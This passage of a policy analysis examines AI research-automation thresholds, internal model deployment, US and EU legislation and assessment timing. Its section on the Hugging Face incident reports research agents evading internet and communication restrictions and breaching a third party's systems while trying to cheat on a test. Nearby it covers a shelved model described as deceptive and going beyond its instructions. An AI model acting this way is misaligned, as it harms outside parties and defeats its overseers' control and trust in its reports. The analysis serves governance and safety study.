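A more basic weakness is that the formula does not measure extra progress, even though Anterola and colleagues justify the fivefold trigger by showing that it represents the same extra progress as doubling the rate for a year. A company that doubled its rate for ten years would gain ten extra years of progress without ever crossing the threshold. In the 134 days before Mythos, Anthropic gained about 10 points more than the 6 or so expected at the baseline rate. That extra gain equals roughly seven months of normal progress. Under a trigger based on accumulated extra progress,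 Anthropic would have been more than halfway to the limit, and another similar gain would have taken it over.

### Whether the cause matters

Anthropic agreed that progress had sped up with Mythos, but attributed this to advances by human researchers. The score of its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave some support to this view, as it was only about one point above the line Anthropic had fitted to its pre-Mythos models. That line rises by 13.6 points a year. Using this rate as the baseline would have raised the ratio for Mythos from 2.66 to 3.2.

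In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

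By August, Anthropic was close to its own threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public risk report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic stated publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators.

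METR's later investigation used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central result from Anthropic's index, which is that the rate of improvement since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the baseline rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate was only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'.

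Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company already had. Whether it has depends partly on how literally one reads the policy. If Anthropic's progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, as METR tentatively estimated, other factors alone would have raised the rate to 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Cotra compares the current rate with the fastest rate before AI contributed much, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

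Anthropic had earlier difficulties with the wording too. In April, the policy compared the rate of progress only with what the company would expect without AI. If progress would have slowed from 16 points a year to 8, but AI kept it at 16, the company would have met the first condition even though its models were improving no faster than before. In July, Anthropic excluded such cases because progress might well continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the new wording, a company could remain below the threshold even if AI agents produced half its progress, with the oversight problems that brings.

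Anterola and colleagues would not make action depend on what caused an acceleration in AI progress, because they argue that any acceleration increases the other risks of AI, for instance by giving defenders less time. This is persuasive for biological defences, since faster progress leaves less time to develop a vaccine whether humans or AI systems caused it. But a threshold for research automation needs some evidence of what caused the acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the previous two years, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models and made more use of reinforcement learning. A rule without a test of cause might have treated this as a sign of self-improvement.

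The same episode shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether progress looks like acceleration. If a regulator measured the normal rate before April 2024, most later progress would look like acceleration. If it kept updating the baseline, a steady acceleration might never look unusual. Anterola and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the baseline period in advance.

### Whether a rate threshold is only an early warning

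Level thresholds fit the downstream approach because they concern a model's abilities, regardless of how quickly its developer achieved them. If Mythos had arrived a year after Opus 4.5 instead of 134 days after, its score of 161 and its biological and cyber results would have been the same, but the rate of progress would have been normal. Only a threshold on the rate would distinguish the two cases, so a developer that adopts one treats acceleration as a concern in itself.

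A defender of the downstream approach can reply that a rate threshold is only an early warning for the domain assessments. If the pace of progress doubled, the developer would test for biological and cyber risks sooner and revise its forecasts. If the results were reassuring, it would not need to do anything else. Part of Anthropic's explanation supports this reading, since it warns that faster AI research could make all the other threats in the company's policy develop very quickly.

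METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also supports it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can therefore cross such a threshold without having a model that is about to cause a catastrophe.

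The reply fails for companies that attach further duties to the threshold. When a company crosses Anthropic's threshold, the policy recommends new safeguards against theft, insiders and misaligned models, even if no biological or cyber result has changed. The alarm would still be a trigger based on research if Anthropic dropped these extra duties, as a defender could argue it should.

A rate threshold also gives a late warning, because it measures progress that has already happened. Mythos's score reflects the work of the people and older models that built it. If Mythos itself made research much faster, the effect would appear only in the scores of its successors. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum standard that every company could adopt. Their three-month requirement adds to the delay. At five times the normal rate, a company would make 15 months of ordinary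 progress in those three months, before anyone could declare the threshold crossed.

Using release dates makes the delay longer and gives companies a way to avoid the threshold. If Anthropic had kept the Mythos model private for another 120 days, the calculated rate would have fallen from 43.6 to 23 points a year, and the ratio from 2.66 to 1.4, even though its researchers could have used the model throughout. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available internally, and suggest that outside auditors might have to establish it.

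Other measurements could give earlier notice. A company knows a model's pretraining loss before finishing the later stages of training, and it can continuously track the share of research that AI performs, as Anthropic recommends. But neither is direct evidence that research has sped up, and loss can fall just because a company bought more chips.

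## Models used only inside the company that built them

A threshold on compute, capability or speed protects people only if somebody applies it to the right models in time. Outside testers can examine a model after its release, but until then the public depends on the company to test it and report the results. The fourth premise of the downstream approach is that these unreleased models are assessed early enough.

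Internal deployment varies in duration and purpose. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that a company could also keep a model to itself permanently. Its lawyers might use the model to draft contracts, and its researchers might use it to write training code for the next model. It can also be hard to say when internal use begins. Anthropic let staff use several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training, and use spread over time. A rule requiring tests "before internal use" would have to specify which snapshot counted and how many people had to be using it.

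### How internal models drop out of a misuse calculation

The method that Anterola and colleagues use to estimate harm from cyberattacks shows why an unreleased model can look safe. They multiply attempts, chance of success and harm per success, as before, by a factor *s* that depends on who can use the model:

*expected harm* = *s* × *N* × *P* × *h*.

Here *N* counts only the extra attacks a year that AI makes possible. The factor *s* is 1 when the public can use the model through the company's servers. It is 2 when anyone can download the model, because attackers can then remove its safeguards. It falls towards 0 as fewer attackers can get access.

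For ransomware attacks on large businesses, for example, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10 percent, or 5,000. They also assume that 60 percent of the added attempts would succeed, because Mythos Preview completed six of its ten attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. They put the harm from each success at $4 million. With public access, the expected harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Nine other kinds of attack bring the total to about $68 billion.

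| Who can use the model | Expected extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $136 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $68 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | $39 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.3 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a $1 billion reference line taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law's definition covers damage from a single incident, while the figures in the table are totals for a year of mostly small incidents. On these figures, a company would need strong safeguards before offering the model to the public but could let its own staff use it freely.

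All the inputs are the authors' assumptions. They chose the numbers of attacks and the success rates without AI to match an estimate that cybercrime currently costs $500 billion, and they did not count the help that AI gives defenders. If cybercrime currently costs only $100 billion, the figure for public access falls to about $14 billion, still far above the line. The figure for vetted users stays below the line even if cybercrime costs $1 trillion, but it depends heavily on guesses about how well a company can screen its customers.

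The internal figure is low because Anterola and colleagues set *s* at about zero for internal use. They break *s* down as

*s* = *A* × *C* × *T* × *D* + *L*,

where *A* is attackers' access to the model, *C* is how much of its capability they get, *T* is how heavily they can use it, *D* is the chance that the company fails to detect them and *L* is leakage. When only staff can use the model, *A* is close to zero and the first term almost vanishes. The result then depends on *L*, which covers theft and similar failures, and nobody has measured it.

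### Theft, insiders and the model's own actions

The table shows how small *L* would have to be. If thieves copied the model and published it at the start of the year, the figure for a downloadable model would apply, and the expected harm would be $136 billion. To keep the risk from such a theft below $1 billion, its annual probability would have to be below 1 in 136, or about 0.7 percent. To keep the risk below $0.01 billion, the probability would have to be below about 1 in 14,000. Thieves who kept the model for themselves would probably do less damage, but a company would still need excellent security to justify the figure in the table.

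Theft and insider misuse are also most likely to involve the most capable attackers. For vetted access, Anterola and colleagues assume that the least skilled criminals have 0.1 percent of the exposure they would have with public access, while state-backed groups have 9 percent because they can pose as legitimate customers. For internal use, Anterola and colleagues assume roughly zero for both groups. But a state that can set up a convincing front company may also be able to recruit one of the developer's employees or break into its network.

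The formula also counts only attacks that people attempt. If a misaligned model sabotages code or breaks out of the system it runs on, there may be no human attacker. The number of opportunities to do so depends on how much work the company gives the model, so heavy internal use increases the risk even though it leaves *s* unchanged.

Lastly, the calculation leaves out what the model helps to build. If staff use an internal model to develop a successor, any harm the successor does belongs in the successor's own calculation. That is reasonable if the company releases the successor, because assessors will then use a higher value of *s*. But if the company keeps the successor internal too, its expected harm is again close to zero. Several generations could pass, each much more capable than the last, without the estimate rising. It would then jump when the company released a model or somebody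 stole one.

Anterola and colleagues treat automated AI R&D separately, with a threshold on the rate of progress, and don't claim that the formula covers this case. They are right that restricted access greatly reduces the harm from misuse by outsiders. But a developer would be mistaken to treat the low figure as an assessment of internal use in general.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

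European and US state laws already deal with internal models to varying degrees. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would add federal rules.

| Rules | Main duties for internal models | Timing | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risk, and report on the model and on serious incidents, if the Act applies | Model report before release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office |
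| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework covering internal use, summarise risk assessments and report incidents | Summaries every 3 months; incidents within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a framework covering internal models and report incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Publish a framework, summarise risks from internal use, undergo outside assessment and report incidents | Summaries every 3 months; outside assessments at least every 6 months; incidents within 72 hours | US Department of Commerce |
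| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Report listed behaviours and abilities | Within 7 days | US Department of Commerce |

The EU's position is the least certain. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a usable product built on a model, such as a coding agent. The Act applies to companies that place either one on the EU market, and to companies that put a system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. A company that gives its researchers in Paris a coding agent may therefore have put a system into service, even if it has never sold the agent. It is less clear that the company has placed the underlying model on the market, which matters because the duties on systemic risk apply to the model.

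Pistillo identifies other ways the Act might apply. An AI company with an office in the EU could count as a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The Act also covers some companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

Two exemptions may put internal models outside the Act. The Act does not apply to systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. A company could argue that an agent writing training code for an unreleased successor is doing this kind of work. A supporter of wider coverage could reply that the successor is the model under development, while the agent is a finished tool that the company uses every day. The agent may also have been built for sale, in which case research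 was not its sole purpose.

Recital 97 of the Act supports both sides. It would exempt a model used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is also debatable whether training a future product is "essential" to that product.

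The dispute matters because the exemptions are strongest for the use that most concerns critics of the downstream approach. A company has a much better claim to be exempt when its scientists use an internal model to design a successor than when its lawyers use the same model to review contracts, which would be hard to call AI research.

Companies that follow the Act's Code of Practice should consider a model's ability to automate AI research when they assess it. But they don't have to send the AI Office their report on a model until they are about to place it on the market, so they may never have to send one for a model they don't release.

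### What California and New York require

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also consider its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. State officials can therefore learn about a model before its release, though they receive only the company's summary, not the tests themselves. The public learns less, because the duty to publish test results begins only when a company releases a model.

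New York's RAISE Act also requires the published framework to cover internal models, and it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. An incident report can alert the state to something that has gone wrong with an internal model, but not to a dangerous ability that has not yet caused an incident.

An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely followed the approach of these laws and a similar Illinois law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act keeps much of that structure but gives the federal government more power to check what companies report.

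### The FRONTIER Act

The bill would impose more duties on "large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They would have to explain in their frameworks how they use test results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. They would also have to pay an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. They would send their quarterly summaries of risks from internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

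A developer counts as "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards, including those for internal use, were adequate. The assessors could see unredacted records and interview staff. They would report at least every six months, and within seven days if they concluded that new information or a change to a model had invalidated an earlier positive finding.

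The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development or internal use of a model if either posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other rule in the table includes such an explicit emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. These orders would be the only way a federal body could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

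The bill's reach depends on how it defines catastrophic risk. A company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model must create a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- help someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources could not
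- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These correspond closely to the risk domains that companies already use, so the FRONTIER Act essentially extends the downstream approach to internal models. Speeding up AI research is not on the list. If a company's agents were improving its models ten times as fast as before, the Secretary could not suspend their use for that reason alone.

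The bill's compute threshold is also a weakness, since the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, according to Kaplan's disclosure in December.

Employees may be the first to notice a problem with an internal model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public, including a developer's own staff, report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department. But the bill omits the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, so an employee who reported a concern could lose their job.

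If passed, the bill would also override state rules on the same subjects, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. State attorneys general could request the reports that companies send to Commerce.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on 23 July 2026 and went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session on it in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, he also wanted to add provisions on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June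 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). Neither bill is known to have become law by early December.

### Whether the AI Incident Reporting Act is an exception

The AI Incident Reporting Act would have Commerce decide which models to cover, using thresholds on capability or other features. A model could be covered even if it were not on sale. A developer would have seven days to file a report once it knew or reasonably believed that a covered model had shown one of the listed behaviours or abilities.

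The bill's list includes dangerous cyber and weapons abilities, attempts to evade oversight and the theft of a model. A separate entry covers evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This entry departs from the downstream approach, because a developer could have to report a model that is unremarkable at biology and hacking and has not yet produced a successor.

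But the entry applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the results could have serious implications for national security or public safety. A defender of the downstream approach could accept this condition, since it makes the duty depend on the danger the research might lead to. President Biden applied similar logic in his National Security Memorandum, directing the Department of Commerce to focus on testing certain abilities, including the ability to automate the development of other models "with such capabilities".

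The word "unprompted" could exclude much more, because automated AI research usually begins when a person gives an agent a task. If "unprompted" means that nobody asked for the research, little of this work would be reportable. In an announcement published by Capitol Releases, Representative Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the bill, instead described the entry as evidence that a model can "autonomously accelerate" the development of more powerful AI. An agent that spends a week improving a training method after a one-line request is working autonomously, but it was prompted. Commerce would have to define "unprompted" in its guidelines, or Congress could replace the word.

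A report would also have limited consequences. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent. It could use the information to prevent a threat to national security or public safety, but no government could use it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. The bill sets no threshold of research automation at which the developer would have to add safeguards, slow its research or otherwise change what it does.

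### Whether extending domain assessments would be enough

A defender of the downstream approach can argue that the problem is timing and access. Companies already have biological, cyber and misalignment tests, and a law could require them to run these tests before staff start relying on a model. The FRONTIER Act shows how legislators could do this without creating a category for research automation. Under the Act, outside assessors would examine internal use, and the government could stop that use in an emergency.

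This would address several of the dangers that the misuse calculation leaves out. Cyber tests would show how much damage a thief could do with the model, which would help the company decide how much security it needs. Monitoring and access controls would reduce the risk from insiders. A misalignment assessment could cover sabotage of the company's own code, as Anthropic's does.

Extending the assessments to internal models would be difficult in practice. A release usually has a fixed date, so the company can finish its tests beforehand, but internal use can grow gradually from a few people trying out a snapshot to a whole research team depending on it. The company also has a reason to start using a model before testing is finished, because its researchers would otherwise have to work without their best tool. A law could require tests once a model had done a set amount of work or gained access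 to important systems, but only the company would have the records needed to check whether either had happened.

Critics can respond that even well-timed domain assessments would measure the wrong things about research. Suppose an internal model scores below the biological and cyber thresholds, follows instructions and does 90 percent of the work on its successor. The company could accurately report in its quarterly summary that internal use poses a low risk of catastrophe, and it might report the same about the successor three months later. Commerce would have no figures showing that research had sped up or that people were reviewing less of it. A company might discuss these matters as risks from the "development" of a model, but the FRONTIER Act does not explicitly require it to.

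The defender is right that legislators can require assessments of internal models without mentioning research automation, and California has already taken a step toward doing so. But the critics object to the content of the assessments, and earlier testing would not address that. To meet their objection within the existing domains, Commerce would have to ask each company what share of its research the model performed, which parts of the next model it could change, and how much of that work a person had checked.

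## Progress between one assessment and the next

Even a thorough assessment of an internal model describes the model only as it was when it was tested. The developer then continues training it, gives it new tools and starts work on its successor. Premise 4 of the downstream approach therefore also depends on how much can change before the next assessment.

### When companies assess their models

Most published assessments accompany a release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, for example, its system card reported tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI R&D and high-stakes misalignment. A release is a convenient deadline for testing because the company can postpone it if the tests go badly, but models used internally are released only after that use has begun, if they are released at all.

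A developer can also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. This gives earlier warning, but a reassuring result may not last, because later training can bring out abilities that the checkpoint did not show.

Some early safety frameworks tied testing to the amount of progress. In 2023, Anthropic planned new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods), and OpenAI planned them after every doubling. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and a doubling just under four. If progress were twice as fast, both times would halve. Tests on such a schedule become more frequent as research speeds up, but only if the company can measure effective compute while its training methods are changing.

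Anthropic now relies more on a regular schedule. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated R&D than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Version 3.4 was the fifth version in less than five months, and Anthropic appears not to have released another by early December.

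If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has already publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, even if staff are already using the model, and the policy sets no deadline for making it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the coverage of internal models. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that explains its decisions to continue development in such a structured way, but they point out that Anthropic still largely reports on itself. They also note that under the company's earlier policy, crossing a threshold could require expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. A deadline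 that starts with the company's own finding could likewise tempt it not to make that finding.

### What the calendar can miss

A Risk Report describes the situation up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes out six months after the current one, the public may wait seven months to read about a change that happened the day after the cut-off. The 30-day rule shortens the wait for a much riskier internal model, but not for every other kind of problem.

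Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. It disclosed that filters against help with biological weapons had not been running on the company's chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presents this as more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage. The filters were still off for these chats when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February. Testing the models more often would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the safeguards.

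The same report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic told the news site Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If assessments were made only before a release, the public would not have learned of Model 2.

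Outside review takes even longer. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR published its review of the automated R&D section of the February report on 8 May. By then, Anthropic was already using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card it had published a month earlier.

### How much progress fits into an interval

The progress that can pass between two assessments is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between them:

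*U* = *m* × *r*₀ × *T*,

where *r*₀ is the normal rate, *m* is how many times faster than normal the company is working and *T* is the interval in years. The table uses 16.4 ECI points a year for *r*₀, the baseline that Anterola and colleagues calculated for Anthropic.

| Time between assessments | Normal pace | Twice the pace | Five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 points | 2.7 points | 6.7 points |
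| 3 months | 4.1 points | 8.2 points | 20.5 points |
| 6 months | 8.2 points | 16.4 points | 41 points |
| 7 months | 9.6 points | 19.1 points | 47.8 points |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were 16 points apart. Opus 4.5 never completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, while Mythos Preview often did. Six months of progress at the normal pace would cover about half of that gap. At five times the pace, six months would cover about two and a half times the gap, so a company could go from a model like Opus 4.5 to one well beyond Mythos Preview between scheduled assessments. Even at the faster pace, 30 days of progress would cover less than half the gap.

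A fivefold speedup is hypothetical, but progress may be running at about twice the normal pace, since METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times. Applied to 16.4 points a year, that estimate would add almost 16 points in six months, about equal to the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because METR used a different baseline.

Average rates also make progress look smoother than it is. Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored about nine points higher, which is more than six months of progress at the normal rate. An interval between assessments that is safe at the normal rate may still contain a jump this large.

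ECI points do not measure danger, and a model's general score may rise with little change in a particular domain, as with GPT-6.2 Astra in biology. A model can also become more dangerous without new training if its developer gives it better tools or a larger token budget. A company that ran general benchmarks every week would see most of the progress in the table, but it would still have to work out what that progress meant for biology or cyber.

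### Safety margins

A developer can allow for progress between tests by acting before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model would be dangerous at a score of 170, and the developer adds safeguards once a model scores 160. At the normal rate of progress, models would take just over seven months to gain those ten points. At twice that rate they would take less than four months, and at five times that rate about six weeks.

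The margin has to cover the time until the next test and the time needed to put safeguards in place afterwards. It also has to cover errors in measurement, because a model that scores 159 might really be at 163. The condition is

*margin* ≥ *m* × *r*₀ × (*T* + *L*) + *e*,

where *L* is the time needed for safeguards and *e* is the possible error. If the company tests every three months and needs another month for safeguards, it should expect up to 5.5 points of progress at the normal rate. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro extended about four points above the central estimate. With an error of that size, the company needs a margin of almost ten points, so the one in the example is only just wide enough. It would need about 15 points at twice the normal rate and about 32 at five times.

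Some companies might prefer to set a margin in months, for example by requiring safeguards when a dangerous model seems to be six months away. To apply such a rule, the company has to convert the six months into points on a test. At the old rate of progress, the margin is 8.2 points. If the pace doubles, those points last three months, and at five times the pace they last about five weeks. The company could recalculate the margin with the current rate, but it can measure an acceleration only after some of it has happened.

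A margin can also be too wide. Thirty-two points is twice the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, so a company with that margin would impose expensive safeguards on models that were far from dangerous. Staff might then treat the threshold as a formality.

More frequent tests reduce the margin a company needs but can't eliminate it. Even if the company tested continuously, progress at five times the normal pace would use up almost seven points during a month spent preparing safeguards. Measurement error brings the total to more than ten. The company could prepare its safeguards in advance or stop work on the model until they were ready. OpenAI chose to stop some of its work in the summer of 2026.

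### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of the agents got around restrictions on using the internet and on communicating with each other. An OpenAI team noticed examples of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not realise how significant they were. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It fixed the problems it knew about and resumed its cyber tests.

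During those tests, agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical for cyber. No human had directed the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Some agents kept going days after finding the answers.

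The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's security alert did not come until 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and made its involvement public on 21 July.

The incident happened during the kind of assessment that the downstream approach relies on. OpenAI was testing the models to find out how capable they were and what safeguards they would need for release, so it ran them without some of the protections in its public products. A company therefore needs strong containment before it begins a dangerous test, when it knows least about what the model can do.

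Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. A news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) describes a similar case at Meta, where a model still in development hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company set up the test incorrectly.

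A Risk Report every three to six months could not have prevented an attack that developed this quickly. About six weeks passed between the first unintended internet access, on 26 May, and the break-in. A review every 30 days would have fallen within that period, but would have helped only if reviewers had examined the right logs and recognised the danger. OpenAI already had a warning in late May and did not act on it in time.

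### How the cyber threshold slowed Astra

OpenAI made its first pauses in response to the incident. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some of the training for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these measures as a setback for its research.

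Astra had played no part in the attack. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, and it announced this the next day. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

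As of 18 August, OpenAI still had many Astra workloads on hold, along with its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It had been running smaller experiments to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards before going further. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, with opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI still limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first to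 a small group that included, according to Fortune (2026), the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the decision to what the company saw as high levels of deception, and to the model's willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done. OpenAI therefore stopped the release because of how the model behaved, not because the model had crossed a new capability threshold.

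### Whether the threshold worked in time

The events of August are the best evidence so far for premise 4. OpenAI slowed the development of its most advanced model because of a cyber threshold, well before release. It didn't need a research-automation threshold to do so, and Astra was still below High in self-improvement. The restrictions more than halved the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed.

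OpenAI also acted before it was certain, restricting the work on 7 August and confirming the Critical rating 25 days later. If it had waited for confirmation, staff would have continued developing Astra under weaker security during those 25 days. Treating a model as Critical when the company cannot rule out that rating has the same effect as a safety margin, but doesn't require an estimate of the rate of progress.

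But the threshold came too late to protect Hugging Face. The model that did the damage was comparable in scale to one that OpenAI had placed a level below Critical, and it had no release date to trigger a full assessment. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks because of the attack, not because of the Astra finding, so the case does not show how strictly it would have responded to a test result alone.

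During the pauses on Astra, researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, so the pauses did not slow all of OpenAI's research. This move makes sense if Astra's cyber skills were the only concern, because the other models presumably lacked them. It would do much less to address a concern about how quickly agents were improving their successors.

However, a research-automation threshold probably would not have prevented the incident. The agents did harm in a cyber test, and OpenAI has not linked the attack to any unusual ability to do AI research. Better containment, wider monitoring and a quicker response to the warnings in May would have been more useful, and a company can introduce all of them as part of its cyber and misalignment assessments. OpenAI assessed its internal models too late, but the incident does not show that it was missing a risk domain.

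OpenAI itself concluded that its framework needed to change. On 18 August it called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with safeguards covering both training and deployment.

It is uncertain whether companies would accept longer pauses. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but they think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. OpenAI's experience shows that a leading company can stop some of its training for two weeks, but pausing for six months while competitors caught up would be much harder.

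### Assessment before training

An assessment of a finished model comes too late if the model can do harm during training. On the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines for such documents, covering technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

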